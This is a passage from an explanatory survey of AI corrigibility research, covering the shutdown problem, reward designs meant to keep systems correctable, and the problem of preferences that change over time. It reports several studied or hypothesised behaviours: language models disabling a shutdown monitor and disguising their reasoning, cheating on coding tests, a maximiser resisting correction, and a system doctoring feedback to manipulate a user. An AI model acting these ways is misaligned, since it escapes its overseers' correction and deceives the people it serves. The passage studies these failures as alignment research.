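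Soares and colleagues think a better way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They find the crane problem harder because the fourth and fifth demands conflict. A true maximiser of U_N would save the 0.01, since preserving people's ability to correct it doesn't advance its current objective. Indifference removes its motive to resist the button but gives it no reason to keep the button working. Even "shut down" is hard to define for a system that is constructing a building, because stopping every machine at once could hurt people.

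### Newer designs

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five demands in every environment where the system can shut down, rewire its own reward or reach catastrophes that its reward function mistakenly scores as good. Nayebi instead uses five separate functions, which reward, in order of priority, waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure higher up the list.

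For a single decision, the best policy under these functions is corrigible, and small errors in learning them cause only a small chance of failure. The guarantee for many decisions holds only with safety margins so wide that they require the system to give each step less than a ninth of the weight of the one before, which rules out long-term planning. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary agent, such as a hacked one, will ever misbehave.

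*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the original goal but changes what the system is rewarded for. The system can refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. Before it acts, it predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused all updates. Its immediate reward is the prediction for the action it takes, plus a small bonus if it accepts updates, and it ignores later rewards.

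Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a target, has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request on the way, and can block such requests by making a detour that costs 1:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change, with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Make the detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
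| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and stops if asked. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal and does not reduce performance before the first request.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the changed goal in their instructions. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. With the ordinary goal, they disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told that they could. With the changed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92% of cases, because the method makes a system accept correction but doesn't improve its goal.

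That is a serious limitation for a superintelligence. Until somebody intervenes, the system acts as an uncorrected maximiser would, apart from the maximiser's resistance to correction, and Hudson accepts that it may do great damage before anyone asks it to stop. It can also still block updates when doing so does not set back its objective. An extension covers successor systems, but it needs a list of the actions that would create an incorrigible successor.

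Elliott Thornley has proposed agents with incomplete preferences, which don't prefer a longer run to a shorter one and so won't sacrifice anything to postpone shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this wouldn't require the agent to be uncertain about its objective. Hudson objects that if such an agent has even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command, it acts as if it were certain to survive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement, that agents accept shutdown requests in specified circumstances, and allows them to encourage shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic.

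*The Veto Variable* describes Christiano's hope that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown during training might make corrigibility a stable attractor, a state that a system tends to return to. A system mostly disposed to keep itself correctable would help people find its remaining faults. This approach doesn't need a perfect formula, but training must instil the disposition firmly enough to survive later training for other things. *The Veto Variable* nevertheless describes building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

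### Feedback that keeps adjusting the reward

In 2025, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that users should keep correcting the reward function while the system learns. If a user asks for help getting fit, the reward might start as a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps walked. A neural network would set this mixture and adjust it according to how satisfied the user says they are. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards by trial and error. They argue that if a system began making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources.

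This approach lets people change the objective after the start, much as companies already fix their products. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied that a system capable enough to plan around its users can learn to influence their feedback. Suppose honest coaching earns a satisfaction rating of 7, and a doctored fitness report earns 9. The adjustment process then strengthens whatever led to the doctored report. Users can penalise the trick once they discover it, but the penalty also rewards tricks they don't discover.

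Byrnes thinks trial and error has some use. He expects developers to be able to train away the flagrant lying of current models because it is easy to see. He also assumes that future systems will learn continuously, so new situations soon become familiar. The exceptions are situations that a system deliberately avoids and actions that nobody can undo. If a system makes 20 new kinds of mistake before its reward is right, and each has a 5% chance of being irreversible, the chance that none of them is irreversible is about 36%. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example assumes that the system lets people act on their concern.

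### When people's wishes change

The assistance game assumes that θ stays the same while the robot learns it. Suppose a woman would rate an evening of reading at 8 and an evening of short videos at 3, but would come to rate the videos at 10 if a system showed them to her every night for a year.

| Whose ratings count | Keep her reading | Switch her to videos |
|---|---|---|
| Hers today | 8 | 3 |
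| Hers in a year | 8 | 10 |
| The average of the two | 8 | 6.5 |

Serving her future wishes gives the system a reason to change them, as with the future raters in Hibbard's first version. Averaging protects her here, but if her later self counts for 80% of the total because she has many years ahead of her, the videos score 8.6 and win. Serving only today's wishes prevents this manipulation but commits the system to opinions she may outgrow. Past wishes sometimes deserve priority, as when the smoker asks at noon for someone to hide her cigarettes that evening.

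Choosing a date doesn't settle which changes are good. Learning to read and becoming addicted both change what a person wants, and the person may later be glad of either change.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that it is a mistake to search for a fixed set of preferences. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values, and review evidence that all four change. People often plan to wait for a larger reward, then take the smaller one when it becomes available. After a difficult choice, they tend to value the option they picked more highly than before. Their judgments also depend on how a question is worded. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die.

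On this view, a system that deals with people for years can't avoid shaping what they want, so designers should govern how it does so. Kanwal and Tran want any change in people's values to be coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs, free of manipulation, and endorsed by those people on reflection. The change should also leave them with more control over their lives. These conditions would rule out the doctored fitness report, and probably the year of videos.

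These conditions are harder to apply to a system that is much better at persuasion than anyone it talks to. If the woman only has to endorse the change afterwards, a thorough enough manipulation will make her endorse it. If she has to endorse it beforehand, she must judge a way of life she hasn't tried. Designers could write the conditions into a fixed objective, but they would first have to decide what counts as manipulation, and the system could change people's opinions about that.
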